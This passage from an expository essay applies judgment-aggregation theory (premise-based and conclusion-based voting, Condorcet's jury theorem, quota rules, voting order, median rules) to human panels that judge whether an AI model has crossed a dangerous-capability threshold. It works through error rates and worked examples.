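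Another problem is when to vote on the method. Rich and Knowlton note that Kornhauser and Sager don't specify whether a court should do this in each case or once and for all. For a danger panel, the choice could determine whether the preliminary vote has any point. Suppose the panelists vote on the method in each case, already know one another's views, and care only about the verdict. Whenever the two procedures conflict, most of the panel agrees with the result of the verdict vote, so that majority would choose verdict voting. The panel would therefore reach the same verdict as if it had skipped the preliminary vote and voted directly on the verdict.

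A panel can reduce this problem by choosing its procedure before it sees any test results. Better still, the developer could write the procedure into its safety framework, so that one choice would cover every model. Fixing the procedure in advance gives up some of the flexibility that Kornhauser and Sager want, but it makes choosing a procedure for its result much harder.

### Reasons chosen after the vote

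A panel that has adopted a verdict can still try to give reasons for it. One method is to ask members whether they think each condition is met, then choose the set of answers that implies the verdict while contradicting as few of their votes as possible. Suppose a threshold requires both p and q, and a panel of five accepts p by 4–1 and q by 3–2 but votes 3–2 that the model has not crossed the threshold. The panel would then report that the model meets p but not q, although most members think it meets q.

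Sometimes the votes support more than one explanation equally well. In the profile where two panelists say "crossed" by different routes, reversing the panel's answer on B opens the exploit route, and reversing its answer on D opens the strategy route. Each change contradicts exactly one more vote, so the method doesn't determine which danger the safeguards should address. Pigozzi, who would choose the verdict and the conditions together by how closely they fit the votes, finds that when the two procedures conflict, there is often a hidden tie like this.

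Another approach is to look for reasons that fit a series of verdicts. Kornhauser and Sager describe a version from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose ideal judge looks for the best principle that fits a court's past outcomes, whatever reasons the court gave at the time. A later danger panel could read earlier verdicts the same way. But no principle fits both verdicts on the spring and fall models, so the panel would have to treat one verdict as a mistake.

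Agreed explanations can also create conflicts. *Explaining legal inconsistency* (Duck-Mayr, 2022) shows that court-made policy can become inconsistent when judges explain their rules in more abstract terms than they use to decide cases. A panel that wrote "the model operates at scale" would give later panels less guidance than one that wrote "six hardened systems are enough".

Giving no joint explanation may be more honest. Each panelist could publish the conditions they relied on, and the developer could apply the safeguards for every route that a member of the majority thought was open. In the split between the exploit and strategy routes, the developer would guard against both. This takes more work than guarding against one, but the panel doesn't have to endorse a reason that most of its members reject.

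## Which procedure gets the right answer more often

When the votes on the conditions conflict with the vote on the verdict, one procedure gives the right answer and the other gives the wrong one, assuming there is a right answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, note that some group decisions are right only in the sense that a legitimate vote produced them. Danger determinations mostly have a right answer independent of the vote, since a model either can break into hardened systems without help or it can't. This is less true of disputes about wording. If nothing settles how many systems are "many", it makes little sense to ask how often panelists get that condition right.

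### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when each voter might be wrong. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability of answering correctly, called competence r, which is above one half but below 1. Each voter's chance of being right is independent of whether the others are right. Condorcet's jury theorem says that the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

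If three panelists each have a probability r = 0.7 of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 90 percent for nine panelists and 98 percent for 25. If r is below one half, the majority of a larger panel is right less often. At r = 0.4, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of nine 27 percent.

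Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. Bovens and Rabinowicz report that it still holds when members differ in competence, if the average is above one half, and when opinion leaders have some influence. A panel with an even number of members needs somewhat more competence.

### Nine panelists and two conditions

The theorem covers a single question, but judging whether a model has crossed a threshold means answering several. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if and only if p and q both hold. Nine panelists each judge both conditions. Each judgment is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

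If the model has crossed the threshold, the premise-based procedure gives the right answer when the majority is right about both conditions. The majority is right about each with probability 0.901, so the chance is 0.901 × 0.901, or 81 percent. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a panelist votes "crossed" only after accepting both conditions, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Because each panelist is slightly more likely than not to miss the crossing, at least five of the nine vote "crossed" only 48 percent of the time.

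If p holds but q doesn't, "crossed" is a false alarm. The premise-based procedure raises one when the majority is right about p and wrong about q, which has a probability of 0.901 × 0.099, or 9 percent. A single panelist makes the same pair of judgments with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent, and five or more of the nine do so only 2 percent of the time.

The table gives the chance that the panel says "crossed" in each case, along with the figures for an "or" threshold.

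| What is true | "And": premise-based | "And": conclusion-based | "Or": premise-based | "Or": conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 81% | 48% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| One condition holds | 9% | 2% | 91% | 98% |
| Neither holds | 1% | under 0.1% | 19% | 52% |

For an "and" threshold, only the top row shows correct detections. For an "or" threshold, the top two rows do, and the bottom row shows false alarms. A panel that votes on the verdict for an "or" threshold will call a harmless model dangerous slightly more than half the time, because a mistake on either of the two conditions leads a panelist to vote "crossed".

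Which procedure is right more often depends on the type of threshold and on whether the model has crossed it. The premise-based procedure is more likely to return "crossed" on an "and" threshold, and the conclusion-based procedure is more likely to do so on an "or" threshold. This tendency makes a procedure more accurate if the model has crossed the threshold and less accurate if it hasn't.

However, the gains are much larger than the losses. On the "and" threshold, voting on the conditions raises the detection rate by 34 percentage points, and raises the false alarm rate by about 7 points when one condition holds. On the "or" threshold, it lowers the false alarm rate by 34 points, and lowers the detection rate by about 7 points when one condition holds.

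### Why a conflict is itself evidence

Alabert and Farré prove that this result does not depend on the numbers chosen. They score each procedure by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, two measures from signal detection. The true positive rate is the chance of a "crossed" verdict when the threshold has been crossed, and the false positive rate is the chance of that verdict when it has not. They calculate the false positive rate for the worst case, in which exactly one condition holds. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect procedure scores 1. In the nine-member "and" example, the premise-based procedure scores 0.72 and the conclusion-based one 0.45. With two conditions and equal weight on the two kinds of error, the premise-based procedure scores higher for every odd panel of three or more members and every competence between one half and 1.

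When the two procedures conflict on an "and" threshold, a majority must have accepted q. The idea behind the proof is to compare how likely the profile of votes is if both conditions hold with how likely it is if only p does. The votes on p are equally likely in both cases, so only the votes on q help to distinguish them, and more panelists accepted q than rejected it. If the vote on q was 5–4 and competence is 0.7, the profile is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if both conditions hold as if only p does. The conflict is therefore evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, which is what the premise-based procedure concludes.

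Alabert and Farré also test a compromise, under which the panel says "crossed" if the members who accept both conditions outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. With eleven panelists and r = 0.7, the compromise detects 61 percent of crossings, with a false positive rate of 2 percent. Voting on the conditions detects 85 percent, with a false positive rate of 7 percent, and voting on the verdict detects 47 percent, with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

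### When voting on the verdict does better

The score doesn't account for how likely the conditions were to hold in the first place. If crossings are rare enough, "not crossed" is still more likely even when a profile favors "crossed" by 2.3 to 1. Bovens and Rabinowicz include these prior probabilities in a model of professors who vote on whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. In their model, voting on the conditions usually gives the right answer more often, but voting on the verdict can do better when the panel is small, its members are not very competent, and each condition is unlikely to hold.

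For example, with three panelists, r = 0.6, and an "and" threshold whose conditions each have an independent 50 percent chance of holding, the conclusion-based procedure is right 73 percent of the time and the premise-based one 71 percent. Both do worse than a panel that always said "not crossed," which would be right 75 percent of the time. The conclusion-based procedure does better than the premise-based one here largely because it comes closer to always saying "not crossed." With nine panelists and r = 0.7, the premise-based procedure does better, at 91 percent compared with 86 percent.

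In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) find the same pattern in simulations. In a small panel of weak judges, a condition can win a majority by luck, so voting on the conditions tends to produce a yes too often. They compare the procedures with an ideal outside decision-maker who knows the panelists' competence and the prior probabilities, and who combines all the votes by the rules of probability. With eleven panelists and conditions that each have a 70 percent chance of holding, simple voting on the conditions comes very close to this ideal.

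In practice, a decision-maker has to guess how competent the panel is. Hartmann and colleagues find that guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. A decision-maker who overrates the panel mostly follows its majorities on the conditions, while one who underrates it may discard good advice.

### Larger panels and longer lists

List shows that if each panelist is right more than half the time, the premise-based procedure's chance of reaching the right verdict approaches certainty as the panel grows, whichever conditions hold. This is not true of voting on the verdict, which is wrong in the conflicts that become nearly certain in large panels when competence is between 0.5 and about 0.71. It misses crossings of "and" thresholds and raises false alarms on "or" thresholds. When a model has not crossed an "and" threshold, both procedures' chances of being right approach certainty, and voting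 on the verdict gets there faster.

The gap widens with more conditions. If OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold consisted only of the exploit route, with its three conditions, nine panelists with r = 0.7 would detect a true crossing 73 percent of the time by voting on each condition, but 16 percent of the time by voting on the verdict, since each panelist has only a 34 percent chance of accepting all three conditions.

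The real threshold also has the strategy route, which requires D and E. Suppose a model meets A, B and C but neither D nor E. The same nine panelists detect the crossing 73 percent of the time when they vote on the conditions and 27 percent when they vote on the verdict. A model that meets only A, B and D falls one condition short on each route. For that model, the false-alarm rate is 16 percent with votes on the conditions and 13 percent with votes on the verdict. In these two cases, voting on the conditions greatly improves detection and slightly increases false alarms.

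A developer who wants better detection can recruit more panelists or better ones. Alabert and Farré calculate how many members a panel needs to detect 95 percent of crossings of a two-condition "and" threshold by voting on the conditions:

| Competence | Smallest odd panel |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 |

Few danger panels could have 95 members, or even 23, so raising competence through better tests and clearer definitions looks more practical than enlarging the panel.

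### Right for the right reasons

A panel can reach a true verdict through false beliefs. Suppose again that p holds and q doesn't, so the model has not crossed an "and" threshold. A panelist who thinks only q holds is wrong about both conditions but still reaches the right verdict. A panelist who thinks neither holds also reaches the right verdict, but is wrong only about p.

Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the right answer for the right reasons from reaching it for any reason. The premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons when a majority judges each condition correctly, even if the majorities differ from one condition to the next. For the conclusion-based procedure, most panelists must each be right about every condition. Whenever they are, a majority is also right about each condition, so the premise-based procedure always does at least as well by this standard.

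For the nine panelists with r = 0.7, the chance of being right for the right reasons is the same whichever conditions hold:

| When only p holds, on an "and" threshold | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 91% | 98% |
| Right verdict for the right reasons | 81% | 48% |

The conclusion-based procedure looks excellent in the top row, but in about half of the cases where its verdict is correct, no majority understands the model correctly.

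How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. List suggests that deliberative democrats and common lawyers will care about the reasons, and that people who judge a procedure only by its results will not. In support of the second group, Bovens and Rabinowicz add that some philosophers count a belief as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. On that view, the procedure that is right more often may be the better source of knowledge even when its reasons are faulty.

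The reasons behind a danger panel's verdict matter in practice, because if the panel is mistaken about which condition the model failed, the developer will watch the wrong ability in the next model.

### Panelists who vote strategically

All these figures depend on panelists reporting what they believe. De Clippel and Eliaz do not assume this. In their model, all panelists want the correct verdict and agree on which conditions imply it and how bad each kind of error is. Even so, a panelist may do better by voting against their own reading of the evidence.

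A panelist's vote changes the verdict only when the others are evenly split. Suppose nine panelists vote on whether a model has crossed an "and" threshold, which requires both p and q, and one of them accepts p but doubts q. If the other eight vote sincerely and split 4–4, four of them have accepted both conditions. Such a split is about five times as likely if the model has crossed as it is if only one condition holds. If the four combinations of true and false conditions were equally likely at the outset, the doubtful panelist should put the chance that the model has crossed at about 65 percent, which makes "crossed" the better vote.

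This kind of reasoning can make voting on the verdict reliable in large panels. Suppose everyone who accepts exactly one condition votes "crossed" a quarter of the time. Each panelist then has about a 60 percent chance of voting "crossed" if both conditions hold and a 36 percent chance if only one does. Because only the first figure is above half, a large panel will almost always be right. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that verdict voting by strategic panelists can nearly always achieve this, so the advantage of voting on the conditions shrinks to almost nothing as the panel grows. List's large panels fail because their members vote sincerely.

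In a panel of any fixed size, voting on the conditions is still at least as good as voting on the verdict, and sometimes better. Panelists can reproduce the result of any strategy for voting on the verdict by saying yes to every condition when they would have voted "crossed" and no to every condition otherwise. Voting on the conditions also allows strategies that a single vote on the verdict does not.

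This is a weaker recommendation than it sounds, because it shows that a good pattern of voting exists but not that panelists would find it. If they used the copying trick, their recorded votes on the conditions would also give no information about what they believed, which would remove one of the main reasons to vote on conditions.

### When a missed crossing costs more than a false alarm

Counting errors is not enough if one kind does more harm. Let c be the chance, before the vote, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let D be the chance that a procedure detects a crossing, and F its chance of a false alarm when there is none. If a missed crossing costs k times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost of the procedure is

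k × c × (1 − D) + (1 − c) × F.

The developer should choose the procedure with the lower cost. For an "and" threshold, the premise-based procedure has the higher D and the higher F, so it is the better choice when

k > [(1 − c) / c] × [(difference in F) / (difference in D)].

For an "or" threshold, the same formula shows when to prefer the conclusion-based procedure.

Suppose each of two conditions has an independent 20 percent chance of holding. Out of 1,000 models, 40 would then meet both conditions, 320 would meet one and 640 neither. On an "and" threshold, the nine panelists with r = 0.7 would make the following errors on average:

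| | Missed crossings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 7.5 | 34.7 |
| Conclusion-based | 21.0 | 8.0 |

Voting on the conditions avoids 13.5 missed crossings but adds 26.7 false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if a missed crossing is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm (k > 26.7 / 13.5 ≈ 2).

The flip point depends heavily on the prior chance:

| Chance that each condition holds | "And": vote on the conditions if k is above | "Or": vote on the verdict if k is above |
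|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 23 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The figures for "or" thresholds are higher because verdict voting produces so many false alarms there. A developer who worries more about missed crossings than false alarms should not automatically choose it.

It is hard to estimate k because most missed crossings would presumably not cause the severe harm the thresholds are meant to prevent. If a missed crossing had a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, its expected cost would be $2 billion. If an unnecessary hold on a release cost $200 million, k would be 10. These numbers are invented, but with a 20 percent chance for each condition, voting on the conditions would clearly be better for an "and" threshold, and the choice would be almost even for an "or" threshold.

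Alabert and Farré approach the same question without a prior because, they argue in the published version of their article, a prior makes sense only where there is earlier experience to base it on. They ask how heavily one must weigh the false positive rate before the conclusion-based procedure does better on an "and" threshold. With eleven panelists, the false positive rate must count about 2.6 times as much as the rate of missed crossings at a competence of 0.6, 11 times as much at 0.75, and 64 times as much at 0.9. A low prior has the same effect as giving false positives more weight, so these weights are easier to reach when crossings are rare.

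Hartmann and colleagues also tried treating false acceptance as worse than false rejection. With eleven panelists, r = 0.7 and a 70 percent chance for each condition, voting on the conditions still did better even when a false acceptance was twice as bad. For an "and" threshold for danger, a false rejection, which misses a real crossing, is probably the worse error, and this strengthens the case for voting on the conditions.

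### Weak conditions and misleading reports

The assumption of equal, known competence is hard to defend. Alabert and Farré suggest estimating competence from past results, such as how often higher courts overturn a judge's rulings. A danger panel has few past cases, and its false alarms are hard to discover, because there may never be evidence that a model kept behind safeguards was harmless.

This table shows how the nine-member "and" example changes under other assumptions. A "false alarm" is a "crossed" verdict when only p holds.

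| Panelists | Detection: premise-based | Detection: conclusion-based | False alarm: premise-based | False alarm: conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on both conditions | 81% | 48% | 9% | 2% |
| Right 80% on p, 60% on q | 72% | 45% | 26% | 13% |
| Right 70% on p, 40% on q | 24% | 8% | 66% | 31% |
| Right 55% when a condition holds, 95% when it doesn't | 39% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
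| Right 70% on both, but with a shared test report | 74% | 53% | 12% | 7% |

In the second row, the average competence is still 70 percent, but the false-alarm rate for voting on the conditions nearly triples. When p clearly holds, the verdict depends almost entirely on q, which panelists judge badly. A developer should therefore consider the panel's competence on its weakest condition as well as its average competence.

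The results are much worse in the third row, where panelists are wrong more often than right about q. This might happen if, for example, the tests systematically make the model look weaker or stronger than it is. Voting on the conditions then produces "crossed" more often when the model has not crossed than when it has. The argument that a conflict is evidence of a crossing also fails, because a majority for q is now evidence against q. Voting on the verdict has the same problem to a lesser degree. No way of counting the votes fixes this, so the panel needs better evidence about q.

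The fourth row describes panelists who say yes only when the evidence is strong. They almost never raise a false alarm, but they miss most crossings under either procedure. Voting on the verdict is particularly bad here because five people must each find the evidence strong on both conditions.

Verdict voting can be more accurate when a panelist's answers on the two conditions depend on each other. In List's extreme case, where each person is right about both conditions or wrong about both, Condorcet's theorem applies directly to the verdict, so the nine panelists would detect a crossing 90 percent of the time under either procedure. A model that meets one condition may also be more likely to meet the other. Hartmann and colleagues found that this link changed their results only modestly, although giving the votes on the verdict some weight helped when panelists were weak.

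Dependence between panelists is more worrying, because they usually read the same test report. In the last row, the report has a 10 percent chance of being misleading about each condition, independently of the others. Panelists are right about a condition 75 percent of the time if the report is sound and 25 percent of the time if it is misleading. Each panelist is still right 70 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), but they now tend to be wrong at the same time.

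The premise-based procedure's detection rate falls by 7 percentage points, and the conclusion-based procedure's rises by 5. Both raise more false alarms. The choice of procedure matters less than before, and even less as the panel grows. A very large panel would reproduce what the report suggests, so either procedure would detect 81 percent of crossings (0.9 × 0.9) and raise a false alarm 9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A second, independent set of tests could improve on those rates, but adding panelists could not.

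## Quotas, voting order and closest-consistent rules

Majority voting makes "crossed" and "not crossed" equally hard to reach. A panel that fears missed crossings more than false alarms might prefer a lopsided rule, such as declaring the threshold crossed unless at least four of the five panelists rule it out, so that two votes for "crossed" are enough.

A quota rule adopts an answer when at least a set number of panelists vote for it. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) let this quota differ from one question to the next, much as constitutional amendments need more votes than ordinary laws. If the panel is to reach exactly one answer on each question, the quotas for "yes" and "no" must add up to one more than the number of panelists. On a panel of five, for example, a quota of 2 for "crossed" goes with a quota of 4 for "not crossed". Both answers could pass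 if the total were smaller, and neither might pass if it were larger.

### Separate quotas on an "and" threshold

Suppose a model crosses a threshold if and only if p and q both hold, and a panel of n members votes separately on p, q and the verdict V. Let a, b and c be the numbers of yes votes needed to accept p, q and V, respectively. The panel can contradict itself in two ways.

It might say "crossed" but reject p. Everyone who accepts V also accepts p, so p gets at least as many votes as V, but it may get no more. If exactly c panelists accept both conditions and everyone else rejects both, then V passes with c votes and p also has c votes. For p to pass too, c must be at least a. The same goes for q:

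c ≥ a and c ≥ b.

The panel might also accept both conditions but say "not crossed". If a panelists accept p and b panelists accept q, the two groups must share at least a + b − n members, and they may share no more than that (or nobody, if the number is negative). Only the shared members accept V, so V is sure to pass only if a + b − n is at least c:

a + b ≥ n + c.

Since c ≥ a, the second requirement implies a + b ≥ n + a, so b ≥ n. No quota can exceed n, so b = n. The same argument gives a = n, and since c ≥ a, c = n too. A verdict of "crossed" therefore needs every panelist's vote, so any one panelist can block it.

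Dietrich and List get the same result for the agenda a, b and "if a then b". Denying "if a then b" means accepting a and rejecting b, so this is the "and" problem in different words. They find that accepting a, rejecting b and rejecting "if a then b" each require unanimity, while the opposite verdicts each need only one vote. They call this "a questionable aggregation rule". If "if and only if" replaces "if-then", no set of quotas works.

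For a threshold of the form "p or q", the roles of yes and no are reversed, so "not p", "not q" and "not crossed" all need unanimity. A yes on any of the three questions then needs only one vote, so a single panelist can trigger the safeguards.

No quotas work for Anthropic's research threshold, "F or (G and H)". As explained earlier, only a dictatorship can decide the threshold's questions separately without contradiction, and a quota rule isn't a dictatorship because it counts everyone equally.

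### Low quotas on the conditions alone

A precautionary quota on each question is therefore incoherent for an "and" threshold. Suppose a panel of five uses a quota of 2 throughout. Two members accept only p, two accept only q, and one accepts neither. Both conditions pass, but the verdict gets no votes. Quotas of 4 can also produce an inconsistency. If three members accept both conditions, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, each condition passes 4–1 but the verdict falls one vote short.

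The panel can still be cautious without contradicting itself if it uses the premise-based procedure, applying the low quota to each condition and deriving the verdict from the results. However, this makes it more likely to overrule a unanimous panel. Majority voting can return a "crossed" verdict that every member rejects only when there are at least three conditions, but the panel with a quota of 2 has just returned one with two conditions.

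The table applies lower quotas to the nine panelists from the previous section, who are each right about each condition 70 percent of the time. The threshold is "p and q".

| Votes needed out of nine | Detection | False alarm, one condition holds | False alarm, neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on each condition | 81% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 on each condition | 95% | 26% | 7% |
| 3 on each condition | 99% | 53% | 29% |
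| 5 on the verdict | 48% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4 on the verdict | 73% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 3 on the verdict | 90% | 29% | 4% |

A developer who wants to catch more crossings seems better off lowering the quota on the conditions than on the verdict. For "and" thresholds, requiring four votes on each condition detects more crossings than requiring three on the verdict. It raises slightly fewer false alarms when one condition holds and more when neither does, though the rates in the latter case are low. There is a small advantage even for "or" thresholds, where requiring four votes on each condition detects 98 percent of crossings when one condition holds, about the same as a majority vote on the verdict, and the false-alarm rate when neither holds is 47 percent instead of 52.

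Like the earlier figures for this panel, these assume that the panelists judge independently.

### A third answer

If the quotas for "yes" and "no" add up to more than n + 1, some votes will produce neither verdict. A panel of five might require four votes for "crossed" and four for "not crossed", and report "cannot rule out" when the vote is 3–2 either way. The panel gives up completeness, one of the requirements in the impossibility theorem, so that it can avoid contradictions.

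Dietrich and List work out how high the quota must be to keep the group's answers consistent when every answer needs the same number of votes. With n voters, the quota must exceed n − n/z, where z is the number of answers in the largest minimal contradiction on the agenda. For two conditions and a verdict, z is 3, so each answer needs more than two thirds of the votes. For OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, each answer needs more than three quarters, because "A, B, C, not crossed" is a minimal contradiction of four answers.

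A panel that avoids contradictions can still fail to draw an obvious conclusion, though. The panel of five that accepted p and q by 4–1 each voted only 3–2 for the verdict, so it would report that both conditions are met and that it cannot rule out a crossing. If every answer has the same quota, only requiring unanimity prevents this on such agendas.

Camps and colleagues set a stricter standard that still allows open answers. If the panel's other answers leave only one way to satisfy the logic of the threshold, the panel must take it. For "p and q", this has the following consequences:

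- If the panel accepts both conditions, it must say "crossed", and the reverse.
- If it rejects either condition, it must say "not crossed".
- If it accepts one condition and says "not crossed", it must reject the other condition and can't leave it open.

Ten of the 27 possible combinations of yes, no and open meet this standard. With only yes and no, four of the eight combinations are consistent. One of the ten has the panel leave both conditions open but still say "not crossed", which can make sense. Suppose p is that the model found the flaws alone, and q is that it built the exploits alone. A panelist who knows from the logs that an engineer helped with one of these, but not which, can't rule out either condition but can rule out that both hold.

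Their method for reaching such answers starts from the share of the panel that accepts each answer. When several answers together imply another, the implied answer gets at least as much support as the weakest of them. The panel then compares the revised support for yes and no. Here is their example, with the shares expressed as votes on a panel of 20, of whom six accept both conditions, eight only p, five only q, and one neither:

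| | Votes, yes–no | Revised support for yes | Revised support for no | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 14–6 | 70% | 55% | **yes** |
| q | 11–9 | 55% | 70% | **no** |
| V | 6–14 | 55% | 70% | **not crossed** |

Support for "not q" rises from 45 to 70 percent because p and "not crossed", which have 70 percent support each, together imply it. This overturns the narrow majority for q. But in the three-member case, every answer ends up with two-thirds support, so the method leaves all three questions open.

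Individual panelists may also want to answer "cannot rule out", for different reasons. Slavkovik gives the example of a robot that must report whether it heard a sound. It might abstain because the noise level was exactly on the cutoff, or because its microphone was broken. Slavkovik would count the first abstention as information and disregard the second. Whether a danger panel should do the same depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, a panelist who abstains because nobody ran the tests has given a good reason to apply the safeguards.

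A third answer also needs its own consequence. Suppose the safeguards apply whenever the panel can't rule out a crossing, which is how OpenAI acted in August 2026. The outcome is then a yes or a no again, and the old conflict can return. Suppose each of three panelists can rule out a crossing if and only if they can rule out at least one of its two conditions, p and q. The first can rule out neither, the second only q, and the third only p. Most panelists then can't rule out p, and most can't rule out q, but most can rule out a crossing.

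### Voting in sequence

A panel can also keep majority voting and take the questions one at a time, with earlier results binding later ones. If the answers so far already settle the next question, the panel adopts what follows from them. Otherwise it votes. The panel can never contradict itself this way, but the order matters. In the three-member case, one panelist accepts both conditions, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, and the six possible orders lead to three different results:

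| Order | p | q | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, V or q, p, V | yes, by vote | yes, by vote | **crossed**, derived |
| V, p, q or p, V, q | yes, by vote | no, derived | **not crossed**, by vote |
| V, q, p or q, V, p | no, derived | yes, by vote | **not crossed**, by vote |

Voting on the verdict last is the same as the premise-based procedure and gives "crossed". Voting on it first gives "not crossed", and the panel must then reject whichever condition comes last, even though two of the three panelists accept it.

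List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls such a process path-dependent and illustrates it with a three-member government. Each minister wants to raise spending in two of three areas (education, health care and defense), and each leaves out a different one. All three oppose a tax rise but agree that raising spending in all three areas would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve two of the spending increases and then have to refuse the third. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass 2–1, and the government must raise taxes even though every minister opposes it.

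List proves that changing the voting order can reverse an answer if and only if the group's separate votes, taken together, are inconsistent. Order can also change an individual's answer. The panelist from the first section who put A, B and C at 70 percent each would call the exploit route open if they judged the conditions first, but closed if they judged the route as a whole first.

Supermajority quotas high enough to prevent contradictions also prevent the voting order from turning "crossed" into "not crossed", but the order may still determine whether there is a verdict. Suppose the same panel of five votes 4–1 for each condition and 3–2 for "crossed", with a quota of 4. If the panel votes on the conditions first, "crossed" follows from them, but if it votes on the verdict first, the verdict stays open. Dietrich and List prove that the order makes no difference if and only if the quotas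 guarantee answers that are consistent and include everything that follows from them. For an "and" threshold with a definite answer to every question, this again requires unanimity for each yes.

Whoever sets the order therefore has power over the result. Fixing the order in advance removes that power but not the incentive to vote insincerely. In the order V, p, q, the panel rejects q, the only condition one panelist accepts. By voting "crossed" against their own view, that panelist can make the verdict pass 2–1, and the panel then has to accept both conditions. They might do this if they cared more about getting q on the record than about the verdict. When the conditions come first, panelists who care about the verdict may misreport a condition instead.

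List thinks that letting earlier answers bind later ones is most plausible when the earlier answers are logically prior, or when precedent, credibility or cost makes them hard to reverse. The first reason favors voting on the conditions before the verdict, since a written threshold defines the verdict in terms of the conditions. Dietrich and List illustrate the problem with the opposite order by imagining a government that first decides to act against a country, then agrees that action is right if and only if the country has weapons of mass destruction. It must then conclude that the country has them, although most members of the government believe that it doesn't. They find this order more disturbing than the reverse because a decision about what to do has settled a question of fact. A danger panel that voted on the verdict first would do much the same when it derived its answer on q.

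The votes can also set the order. Under what Slavkovik calls the ranked agenda rule, the panel adopts the answer with the most support, then the next, and skips any answer that contradicts those it has already adopted. In the panel of 20, p and "not crossed" have 14 votes each, so the panel adopts them first and must reject q. In the seven-member example from earlier, where three accept both conditions and two accept only each one, both conditions have five votes and "not crossed" has four, so the panel adopts the conditions first and the verdict is "crossed". The chair no longer chooses the order, and when majorities conflict, the panel rejects the answer with the smallest one. The rule can't settle the three-member case, where all three majorities are 2–1.

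### The closest consistent set of answers

Another approach compares whole judgment sets and treats no question as prior. List every consistent set of answers, count how many of the panelists' individual answers each one contradicts, and choose the set with the lowest total. Pigozzi borrowed this idea from computer science, where programs use it to merge conflicting databases. In the three-member case, four sets are consistent:

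| Possible result | Panelist 1 (accepts both) | Panelist 2 (only p) | Panelist 3 (only q) | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, **crossed** | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| p, not q, **not crossed** | 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| not p, q, **not crossed** | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| not p, not q, **not crossed** | 3 | 1 | 1 | **5** |

The panelists' own three judgment sets, which are also the results of the different voting orders, tie at 4. The majority's answers, "p, q, not crossed", would score only 3, but they are ruled out because they are inconsistent. Pigozzi takes the tie as a sign that the votes don't contain enough information to pick one result, and notes that the group might settle on "not crossed" because two of the three tied results include it. That argument seems weak, because the two results give different reasons why the model is below the threshold, and each matches the views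 of just one panelist.

Counting agreements gives the same ranking as counting disagreements, so the rule can also be stated as choosing the consistent set whose answers received the most votes in total. Theorists call this form the median rule. Endriss and colleagues point out that it matches majority voting whenever the majority's answers are consistent. When they aren't, the result depends on the size of each majority. In the seven-member example, accepting "crossed" contradicts 8 individual answers, while rejecting one of the conditions instead contradicts 10, so the result is "crossed".

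With two conditions, the median rule and the ranked agenda rule always give the same result, but on longer agendas they can differ. In an example from Slavkovik with 17 people and five linked questions, the ranked agenda rule keeps an 11–6 majority and overrides two 10–7 majorities. The median rule keeps the two 10–7 majorities and overrides the 11–6 one, because that result has 49 votes in its favor and the other has 48.

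Pigozzi suggests breaking ties by preferring the result that spreads disagreement most evenly. This doesn't help in the three-member case, because each tied result agrees completely with one panelist and contradicts each of the others twice.

### Weighting the questions

Unequal weights do break the tie. The next table shows the total disagreement when a contradiction on some questions counts double.

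| Possible result | Equal weights | Verdict counts double | Conditions count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, **crossed** | **4** | 6 | **6** |
| p, not q, **not crossed** | **4** | **5** | 7 |
| not p, q, **not crossed** | **4** | **5** | 7 |
| not p, not q, **not crossed** | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Giving the verdict any extra weight produces "not crossed", but doesn't settle which condition failed. Giving both conditions any extra weight produces "crossed". Choosing the weights therefore means choosing again between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on which questions are on the list. If the panel also voted on whether the safeguards apply, and that question had the same answer as the verdict, the verdict would in effect count twice.

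One can reasonably argue for giving the verdict less weight, because a panelist who changes their mind about q may have to change their verdict as well, and the plain count treats this as two disagreements. Slavkovik describes an alternative, the geodesic distance, which counts the steps between two judgment sets when each step goes to the nearest consistent set in between. Moving from "p, q, crossed" to "p, not q, not crossed" then takes one step, because no consistent set lies between them. By this measure, "crossed" has a total disagreement of 2 in the three-member case, the two results that reject one condition have 3, and the result that rejects both has 4. This breaks the tie in favor of "crossed", which is also the result under the premise-based procedure.

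### How hard the rules are to compute

Quota rules and the premise-based procedure need little more than counting. Endriss and colleagues prove that the median rule is much harder to compute in general. It is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and belongs to a class whose problems would need answers to many NP-complete problems at once. They also show how to write it as an integer program, a standard form that existing software can often solve.

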